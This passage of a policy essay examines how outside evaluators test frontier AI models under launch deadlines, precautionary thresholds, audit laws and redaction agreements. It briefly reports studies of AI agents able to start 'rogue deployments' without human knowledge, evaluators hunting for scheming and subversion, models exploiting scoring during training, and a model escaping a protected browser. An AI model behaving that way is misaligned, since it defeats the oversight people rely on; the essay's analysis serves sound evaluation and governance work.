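The comparison with AI testing is loose. An FDA reviewer starts with the company's completed trials, and the deadline shortens only the time for studying them. A launch date also limits how much evidence an AI evaluator can gather, which could make the effect worse. But unlike the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug, an evaluator usually cannot stop a launch, so a hurried evaluator is less likely to make the mistaken decision. The drug studies also measured how approvals turned out. An approval is favourable and decisive however close to the deadline it comes, so the studies cannot show whether deadlines lead reviewers to drop their caveats.

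### The cost of waiting

Developers have reasons to keep testing short. A delay costs sales and may let a competitor launch first. It also hurts users, particularly if the new model is safer than the one it would replace. Longer assessments also require the developer's staff to spend more time providing access, answering questions and fixing faults.

Security is another concern. To find out what a model can do if its safeguards fail, SecureBio asks for versions without filters or safety training. Such a version would be useful to an attacker, and each person given access adds to the risk of a leak. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing must protect both parties. Developers want to protect their systems, and evaluators need to keep some test questions private because a developer that knew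 them could prepare a model for them.

Outside tests are also only part of the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company used both automated benchmarks and expert assessments to test GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. The four days SecureBio received were therefore a small part of the testing before launch, but they matter more to a relying party that does not want to take OpenAI's word for the rest.

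More outside testing doesn't always have to delay a launch. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues note that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That is about 30 business days, more than the 20 that AEF-1 suggests.

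Evaluators who start that early have to work with unfinished versions. The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra shared the same underlying model, yet a change to the safeguards raised refusals on one test from 2.1% to 100%. Evaluators could reasonably measure capabilities early and leave a shorter period for testing the final safeguards. They would still need to repeat some capability tests if the developer trained the model further.

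### Minimum testing periods

The simplest remedy is a minimum testing period. In the invented example, extending the period from four to 20 days lowers the bound from 14% to under 1%. The longer period also gives the evaluator time for elicitation and for retesting after a repair.

Evaluators cannot easily insist on more time by themselves, because a developer can choose an evaluator who will accept five days. Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it.

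A law that sets a minimum testing period would have to define when the period starts. If any version of the model counts, a developer could hand over an early one and replace it on day 19. The law could instead add a few days whenever the developer makes a change that could alter the results. SecureBio had a week between receiving the updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which was evidently enough time to confirm one repair.

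Twenty days would be longer than necessary for a model that is plainly weaker than others already on the market, but too short to answer some questions about a much stronger one. The evaluator would also still face a deadline. A developer could reduce that pressure by promising in advance what it will do if the result is inconclusive, such as releasing the model only to a small group while testing continues.

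### Assessment on a calendar

METR has tried separating assessments from launches. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), it argued against relying on closed-door tests by a few organisations just before release. Its *November 2025 progress report* set out a plan to assess each company periodically instead of examining one model at a time.

METR published the first result, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

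METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. It limited this conclusion to February and March 2026 and expected the risk to increase substantially in the following months. No launch depended on this answer, which would have been of little use to a product manager who needed permission for an imminent launch. The schedule and the agreements, which gave the companies no right to approve the report as a whole, may each have made it easier to publish a qualified finding, but one pilot is not enough to separate their effects.

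Periodic reports go out of date. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It had calculated two doubling times for the time horizons of recent models, 89 and 131 days. If either rate held, time horizons would grow roughly four- to eightfold between mid-March and mid-December. A company could also release a much stronger model the day after an assessment ended.

UK AISI says testing at intervals and after important changes can fill these gaps. A new round might begin when a model in training beats the previous best, when a developer gives a released model new tools, or when outside research makes it easier to draw out a model's abilities.

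Participation in METR's pilot was voluntary, and any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR says it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers. Scheduling an assessment away from a launch relieves time pressure, but the evaluator still has to consider whether the company will take part again.

### Evaluators who start during training

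Embedded evaluators, such as the METR and Accenture staff at Anthropic, could begin work while the developer is still training a model. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is interested in a similar arrangement. By the time a launch approaches, these evaluators can have their tests running and know from earlier versions which results are unusual. In the invented example, the three days of preparation would already be over, so a five-day period would allow 100 runs instead of 40, and the bound after a clean record would fall from 7% to 3%.

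These evaluators could also find evidence that tests of a finished model miss, such as signs that the model learned to exploit its scoring system during training. Apollo Research argues that a third party could review sensitive details of a training run and publish only its conclusion. This would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets, which answers part of the security objection, although readers would see none of the evidence.

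Apollo thinks outsiders can contribute specialist knowledge of scheming, the covert misbehaviour it looks for, and could spread the cost of that expertise across several developers. This would work only if outside reviews became normal practice, because one cooperative company would not provide enough work.

Months inside a company may affect an evaluator's judgement. In the experiment by Murrie and his colleagues, forensic experts shifted their scores after just being told which side had hired them. An embedded evaluator has far more contact with the client. Rotating staff could limit this effect, but each newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems, which would use up some of the head start.

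Starting early does not move the launch date either. After SecureBio reported the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI took a week to send an updated variant. An embedded evaluator who found the same fault two days before a launch would have to report it as unresolved, unless the developer agreed to wait.

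## Thresholds and laws that call for a closed-out review

When an evaluator reports a fault as unresolved, somebody at the company has to approve or refuse the launch with an open question on file. Company safety boards and government officials usually prefer a closed-out review, meaning one recorded as finished with no open questions.

Officials have practical reasons to want a clear answer. They may later have to defend a decision to a court, a legislature or the press. "The evaluator found that the model was below the threshold" is easier to defend than "the evaluator could not tell, and I thought the risk was acceptable", because the second answer exposes the official's own judgement. An agency that oversees several developers should treat similar cases alike, and it can compare two verdicts more easily than two sets of caveats. Open cases also pile up, and a manager who has to explain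 a long list of them will look for some to close. Sometimes the form has only "yes" and "no" boxes, with no way to record that the evaluator could not find out.

These thresholds and laws favour decisive answers, whether or not the client likes them. But an answer the client likes ends the review sooner, because a finding that a threshold has been crossed leads to more work on safeguards.

Some thresholds are much easier to settle than others. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes compute thresholds, which specify how much processing went into a model, from capability thresholds, which name an ability relevant to some threat, and risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of harm. Legislators have used compute to decide which models a law covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois, California and New York all set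 the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which a developer can check against its own records. An evaluator, however, has to judge whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and may not know the answer.

### Rocket seals and budget forecasts

The space shuttle programme shows that a problem can be marked closed before anyone has solved it. Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed to seal. The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the US president, found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had long known that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings in these joints. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center tracked the erosion in problem reports. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close them, although it acknowledged that a full solution was some time away. By late January, just before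 the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the commission that this was an error by the staff who ran the system.

Closing the reports probably didn't cause the launch. Thiokol's engineers, who were closest to the joint, knew the question was still open. They argued against launching in the cold the night before, and managers overruled them. But the commission found that the senior officials who gave the final approval were unaware of the joint's recent history, and people in that position depend on the file. The closed reports were both decisive and favourable to the launch, so we can't use this case to separate the pressure for a decisive answer from the pressure for a favourable one.

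The economist Charles Manski describes a purer demand for decisiveness in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011). The Congressional Budget Office estimates how bills before the US Congress would affect federal spending and revenue. In March 2010 it forecast that the health-care reform then under debate would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The actual effect depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to rules that did not yet exist, but the office gave its headline figure without a range. Manski wants the office to publish intervals, but a former director told him that Congress would be displeased with them.

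Congress wants one number because its budget rules compare a bill's cost with a limit. A range from a large saving to a large cost would not settle whether the bill complied. The office is nonpartisan and gains nothing if a particular bill passes, so the pressure Manski describes is for a decisive answer, favourable or not. He relies on examples and conversations, and doesn't measure how often this pressure changes what forecasters write.

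### Three defaults for an inconclusive result

An organisation with an inconclusive result can treat the threshold as not crossed, treat it as crossed, or order more testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs, allows the third option. Staff run automated tests and compare the scores with "indicative thresholds", levels chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have a dangerous capability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or recommend "deep dive" research, such as laboratory studies and testing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

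Someone has to decide whether people may use the model while research continues, so "more testing" is a full answer only if the policy also sets an interim rule. OpenAI partly provides one by promising to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal ruling.

The default also affects how good the testing will be.

| Default | What the developer does meanwhile | Effect on testing |
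|---|---|---|
| Treat as not crossed | Releases the model without extra safeguards | Weak tests cost the developer nothing |
| Treat as crossed | Applies the safeguards | The developer gains from stronger tests, which might justify lifting them |
| Test further, with release allowed | Releases the model while testing continues | The developer has little reason to hurry |
| Test further, with safeguards or a delay | Waits, or applies the safeguards for now | The developer wants a quick answer |

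Suppose an evaluator with four days finds nothing alarming but cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Under the first default, the developer has no reason to offer 20 days next time. The second gives it a reason, because it can remove the safeguards only with firmer evidence. The choice of default also changes the pressure on the evaluator. Under the first, the developer can accept an inconclusive report and mainly fears a finding of "crossed". Under the second, it wants "not crossed" and may press for that finding when the evidence falls short.

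*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that all-or-nothing thresholds make partial evidence likely to be read as "not crossed". Building a biological weapon takes many steps, and if a model fails at one, the developer can point to that step as evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The essay proposes warning levels below the main threshold, each triggered by scores that developers commit to in advance. This would leave them less room to reinterpret results they dislike. Partial evidence would then count towards escalation, and anyone who wanted to stay at the lower level would have to justify it.

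Human judgement would still play a part, according to the essay. Each extra level also adds a boundary where results can be inconclusive. But a mistake at a low boundary would be less serious, because the policy would require only somewhat more testing or security there.

### When precautions are worth taking

A board can make a firm decision without a firm finding. Suppose precautions cost C and prevent the harm, while a failure without them costs H. If p is the probability of that failure, going without precautions costs pH on average. Precautions are worth taking when C is less than pH, which means when

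p > C / H

With C = 1 and H = 10, the break-even probability is 10%. If an evaluator puts the probability of a failure at 20%, the expected loss is 1 with precautions and 2 without them, so the board should take them even though the failure probably won't happen. Someone who insisted on a verdict first might reasonably pick "not crossed", since that has an 80% chance of being right, and would then make the worse decision by skipping the precautions.

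The evaluator does not need to know the probability precisely. If the evidence supports any figure from 12% to 40%, the decision is the same because the whole range is above the 10% threshold. If the range is 5% to 40%, the decision could go either way. The board needs to see the range because a single best guess of 20% could come from either case.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of the cost of more testing. The next table spreads the same costs and risks evenly over a year and assumes that testing takes three months. The figures exclude the cost of running the tests.

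| Policy | Average cost if testing settles the question | Average cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions and no further tests | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Precautions all year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three months of testing without precautions | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Three months of testing with precautions | 0.40 | 1.00 |

In the last two rows, the board drops the precautions after three months if the tests show they are unnecessary, and otherwise takes them for the rest of the year. Testing under precautions costs the least if it settles the question, and if it doesn't, the board has lost only the price of the tests. Testing without precautions risks a failure during the three months, a risk that costs 0.5 on average.

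The rule depends on estimates that are often much weaker than these. If the precautions would stop only half of failures, the break-even probability doubles to 20%, and the board has no clear reason to act. For a catastrophe, H might be 10,000 times C, which would put the break-even probability at 0.01%. No short test could come close to showing that the risk is that low, so under the rule almost every capable model would need precautions. A developer could fairly reply that C is larger than it looks. For example, safeguards against hacking also block people who defend networks, and OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model could interrupt legitimate work.

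The answer also depends on whose losses the board counts. The developer bears most of C, while strangers may bear most of H, so a board that counts only the company's own losses will take too few precautions.

### OpenAI from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI also treats the abilities shown in any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so an inconclusive result counts against the model. But the framework describes this as something OpenAI has done "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

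OpenAI used this approach for hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it "treated as" having High cyber capability. With that wording, OpenAI informed readers about the safeguards without claiming that the tests proved the capability. A summary with only "rated High" loses the distinction. But if OpenAI treats every strong model as High, customers learn less from the rating about what each one can do.

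A model reaches the next level, Critical, for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote of its unreleased Astra model that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had reached this view the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.

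OpenAI acted on that inconclusive result at once. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for risky actions during training and evaluation. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold."

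In the 25 days between the first statement and the last, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. These results show strong ability, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether its examples were enough.

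Most of the precautions came before the firm finding, as the C/H rule would recommend. OpenAI still began rolling out Astra two days after the Critical ruling, because it concluded that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is harder to tell whether "cannot rule out" had the same effect as "crossed" would have. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August it paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest, for which it may have considered those controls sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown followed from the framework. Eleven days later,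 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. A precautionary default therefore depends on the company's willingness to keep it when doing so becomes expensive.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic used a similar default in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of security and misuse protections. The model's *System card* (2025) reported that Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* later found that existing tests revealed only a limited amount about the risk, partly because models quickly reach top scores on the question-and-answer tests that made up about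 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations. Epoch still judged the precautions largely justified, because the available evidence made the danger plausible.

Anthropic's policy has since moved away from verdicts on thresholds. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. This lets Anthropic reach qualified conclusions such as "very low but not negligible", its phrase for one category of weapons risk. It also makes the policy harder to enforce, because outsiders can check whether a company acted when a score passed a stated threshold but can't easily show that an overall judgement was wrong.

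Anthropic still decides whether its models cross two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, notes on the same system card, a model meets CB-2 if it can significantly help attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, partly because the model was poor at judging how complex an experiment should be.

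In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2. The system card also stated that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because helping a capable team is not the same as helping it make a new weapon that could cause a catastrophe. But the second statement could be read as a description of CB-2, and the judgment depends on where Anthropic draws the line between the two kinds of help, which a plain "not crossed" doesn't convey.

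MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the next ruling. Anthropic had again concluded that its model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. MCNAIR found that this conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model, and it failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

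Bad advice that experts see a model give is relevant evidence about it, but relying on such failures is also the missing-piece reasoning that the essay on warning levels criticises. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could not exclude a danger. Its CB-2 rulings instead rely on weaknesses that testers observed, which a better prompt or a more skilful user might get around. The published reasons do not show how Anthropic would rule if such weaknesses disappeared and the evidence became truly inconclusive.

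Comparison with an earlier model can also close a review. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This saves work when the earlier review was sound. If that review missed something, the later one has the same gap, and nothing in its own file shows this.

### What the rules ask an examiner to state

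Company policies determine what happens to a model. Most of the new laws instead concern whether a company follows its own policy, which is easier to answer with a yes or no.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but that the Code does not define these in practical terms. They propose the deepest access, including to a model's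 internal workings, when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

The Code does not require evaluators to give their opinion in a particular form, so they can report an inconclusive result. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable and must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. A qualified finding should therefore lead to a larger margin, but no particular finding automatically blocks a release.

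Illinois has the most detailed rules for an outside opinion. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual audits starting in 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main safety section. In the report, the auditor must also describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the audit was done. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

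This leaves room for something like a financial auditor's "except for" opinion. Suppose a developer has tested every model as promised except one, for which it has no records. The auditor could find substantial compliance and describe the missing records as a material deviation. The statute has no separate wording for an auditor who can't tell whether the developer complied. But auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and in finance those allow them to disclaim an opinion. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so refusing to provide them could itself break the law.

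A qualified report would become public in redacted form within 30 days. Levi and colleagues put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the attorney general would have to seek them in court. A deviation in the report could help the attorney general find a case, but a qualified opinion alone carries no fine. The law also forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result.

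The Illinois auditor certifies compliance, which may reveal little about danger. The developer writes the framework and defines its thresholds. If the framework treats an inconclusive test as "not crossed", the developer could release a model after such a test, and the auditor could truthfully find that it had complied. The statute allows several tiers of threshold, so a developer could include warning levels. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that reported "we could not tell" as "the model is safe" would be taking some legal risk.

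Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This will make models easier to compare, but a format with fields only for a score and a verdict would leave out the caveats. The statute does not prohibit a field for "inconclusive" or for the conditions of the test.

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's existing frontier AI law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let approved private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Certification would be a decisive answer, since a developer either has it or doesn't. Another California bill, AB 1405, would set up a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but leave the consequences of their conclusions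 to other laws.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company would face no legal consequence under it if its auditor issued a qualified opinion.

| Rule | Outside examiner's task | Is a qualified opinion possible? | What follows from one |
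|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluate riskier models | Yes, in any form | The developer weighs it with a safety margin |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance every year | Yes, through "material deviations" | Publication, and possible enforcement if the deviation broke the law |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Certify models | Hardly, since a certificate is all or nothing | Without a certificate, no special protection in court |
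| California AB 1405, as introduced | Follow rules for AI auditors | Yes | Depends on other laws |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Does not arise | Nothing |
| White House accord | Audit signatories | Nothing in law prevents it | No legal consequence |

None of these rules requires the examiner to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and none makes an inconclusive result count as a crossed threshold. Illinois also doesn't require auditors to state how much confidence readers should place in their findings. Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels to convey this.

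### Who has to prove what

Regulators have a good argument against hedging every conclusion. If a duty begins only when a model is shown to be dangerous, a developer can avoid it by raising doubts about the evaluation. The developer could object that the test network had no live defenders, that the comparison group was small, or that another team might have got a different score. Each objection may be true, but there is always another to raise. A regulator who waits until none remain will never enforce anything, so the law needs a deadline and a rule for deciding on the evidence available by then.

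This is an argument for requiring a definite decision, even if the finding remains uncertain. A law could require developers to apply safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a capability, as OpenAI says it has done. Doubt would then trigger the safeguards, so developers would no longer benefit from it. They might complain that the rule punishes them for the immaturity of the science. The C/H rule could help determine how strict the safeguards should be, since a less burdensome precaution such as closer monitoring needs much less evidence than a ban on release.

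Some campaigners against advanced AI have a more fundamental objection, that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. Because experts disagree widely about whether such systems could cause human extinction, the campaigners conclude that a developer should have to demonstrate safety before it continues. Evaluators instead assume that work may continue until someone demonstrates a danger. Charities and governments often pay for that demonstration, and the developer can cite a reassuring result. UK AISI has stated that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

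The history of Astra supports part of this charge. The ruling that slowed its development came from OpenAI's own evaluations and experts, under a policy that OpenAI wrote and can change. No outsider could have imposed it. But OpenAI also accepted some of the burden by restricting its own model before anyone had proved the danger.

Defenders of evaluation answer that the burden of proof falls on the public by default. In most countries a company may sell a new product until a law restricts it, and lawmakers need evidence before they act. American drug makers have had to prove that their products work before selling them only since 1962, after decades of earlier regulation and a disaster abroad had prepared the way. Evaluators can supply that evidence for AI, and a law requiring testing is easier to pass if competent testers already exist.

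Requiring developers to prove their models safe before release would not remove the pressure for decisive answers, because developers would want the word "safe" from their evaluators more than they do now. Some doubt always remains after testing, so a legislature would have to decide how much to accept. If it accepted none, no developer could meet the standard, which is what some campaigners want.

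## Who controls the published account

Even if a law required proof of safety, most people relying on that proof would read only a short published version of it. An evaluator may write a careful report with many conditions, but then the developer's lawyers check it for secrets, the evaluator prepares a public version, and the developer condenses the result into a few lines of its system card. Each of them may have a good reason to cut a sentence, so a caveat can disappear without anyone trying to mislead.

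How much of this an evaluator can prevent depends on its agreement with the developer. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which publication arrangements they had used. In some of the options listed, the evaluator publishes the report, either without the company's approval once the model is out or only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. In others, the company publishes it, either after its own review or under an advance promise to print an independently written report in full.

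### What company reviewers changed

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these reviewers would look only for confidential information and intellectual property. It also said the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

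OpenAI had more legal power over the report than it used. It could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That perhaps included METR's conclusion that the model fell short of the Critical threshold, which relied partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR disclosed all this and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Without such a note, outsiders could not have known whether OpenAI had approved the report unchanged or altered it.

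METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 allows a closer comparison. On an online forum, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1.

He wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for several models, and METR's post did not specify which one METR had tested. Sato confirmed that it was gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, and acknowledged that OpenAI's system card had made this clearer than the post did. A customer using a faster version would need to know that METR's results might not apply to it.

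This comparison reveals no lost caveat, but outsiders still have to take METR's word about the passages they can't read.

Readers can check a developer's summary more easily when the evaluator also publishes its own account. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) notes that Apollo released a paper with detailed explanations and additional results alongside the system card for OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI's shorter account kept the important caveat that Apollo had not designed its tests to assess directly whether the model could cause a catastrophe. Likewise, readers of the brief verdict on self-improvement in the GPT-5.6 system card can find METR's three estimates in METR's post.

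### The British dossier on Iraqi weapons

A British government inquiry documented an older case in which the public account left out the assessors' caveats. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that drew on secret assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials who weigh intelligence for ministers. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators found no stockpiles. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, then compared the dossier with the secret assessments and published its review in July 2004.

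In March 2002 the JIC described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes as "sporadic and patchy", and in August it acknowledged that it knew little about Iraq's work on chemical and biological weapons since late 1998. The Butler Review concluded that the dossier did not make these limits clear enough, which it called a serious weakness. Readers could easily have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. The prime minister, Tony Blair, may have strengthened that impression by describing the intelligence to Parliament as "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

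The dossier's most famous claim, that Iraqi forces could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, did not specify which weapons. Officials thought the original report probably concerned battlefield munitions, but some newspapers presented the claim as a threat to British bases in Cyprus. Butler's committee concluded that the JIC should not have included the claim without explaining what it believed the report referred to.

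The JIC itself had taken responsibility for the dossier, so the caveats were lost even though the assessors controlled the text. The committee found no deliberate distortion, and judged that the dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond. It thought the government's wish for a document supporting its policy had put a strain on the JIC's neutrality. An AI evaluator with full editorial control could face a similar strain if it wrote a summary for a product launch.

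The dossier was more decisive than the assessments behind it, but it also favoured the government's policy, so the case doesn't distinguish pressure to be decisive from pressure to support the policy. Outsiders can find lost caveats when they have the power to read the secret versions, as Butler's committee did. No equivalent body routinely compares AI evaluators' confidential reports with what the public receives.

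### Two pilots at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

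Apollo obtained better terms for the pilot it announced in November. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for scheming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's description of what it may publish.

| | METR and Redwood | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | A broad summary | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
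| What OpenAI may redact | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | Nothing independently | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo's limitations will include the questions it could not assess, so it has room to report an inconclusive result.

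A rule against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable can be hard to apply. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails may embarrass OpenAI, but it may also help an attacker, so OpenAI could have an honest reason to object to publishing it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction matters most in such cases.

An invented example shows how much this right matters. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports and describe a serious problem in 20 of them. Before publication, developers remove the description of the problem from 10 of those 20 reports and redact harmless trade secrets from 24 of the other 80. The next table covers the 90 published reports that mention no serious problem.

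| What evaluators may disclose | What the reader sees | Number of reports | Share with a hidden problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about redactions | No problem | 90 | 11% |
| Whether the developer redacted anything | No problem and no redactions | 56 | 0% |
| | No problem, but some redactions | 34 | 29% |
| Whether redactions affect the conclusions | No effect on the conclusions | 80 | 0% |
| | An effect on the conclusions | 10 | 100% |

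If evaluators can disclose nothing about redactions, readers have to suspect every reassuring report equally. If evaluators can disclose only that a report was redacted, readers can clear 56 developers but will doubt 24 others that only protected trade secrets. If evaluators can also explain the redactions' effect, readers can clear those 24 as well and know which ten reports to question. Developers would then gain less from hiding a problem. Real evaluators miss problems too, so a report without redactions would not guarantee that a model is safe.

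Apollo faces tighter limits on publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Requiring attestation is defensible because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. Bucknall and colleagues say evaluators need, among other things, assurance that a developer's information is accurate and reliable. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, and no surviving record proves it. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo may report the refusal and explain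 how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot tell readers what the engineer said.

The agreement also limits Apollo to certain claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A favourable finding would therefore cover only the selected models and periods, and a one-line summary could easily omit that limit.

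### Why developers keep evidence private

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. METR's November study of Anthropic drew on unreleased benchmark scores, forecasts and interviews with researchers. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, "We redacted a lot", in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That could increase the risk METR was studying.

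Confidentiality can also give the evaluator better evidence. A developer that expects everything to be published will probably show an outsider less. METR has called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of intellectual property, and it values receiving technical details that it is not allowed to share.

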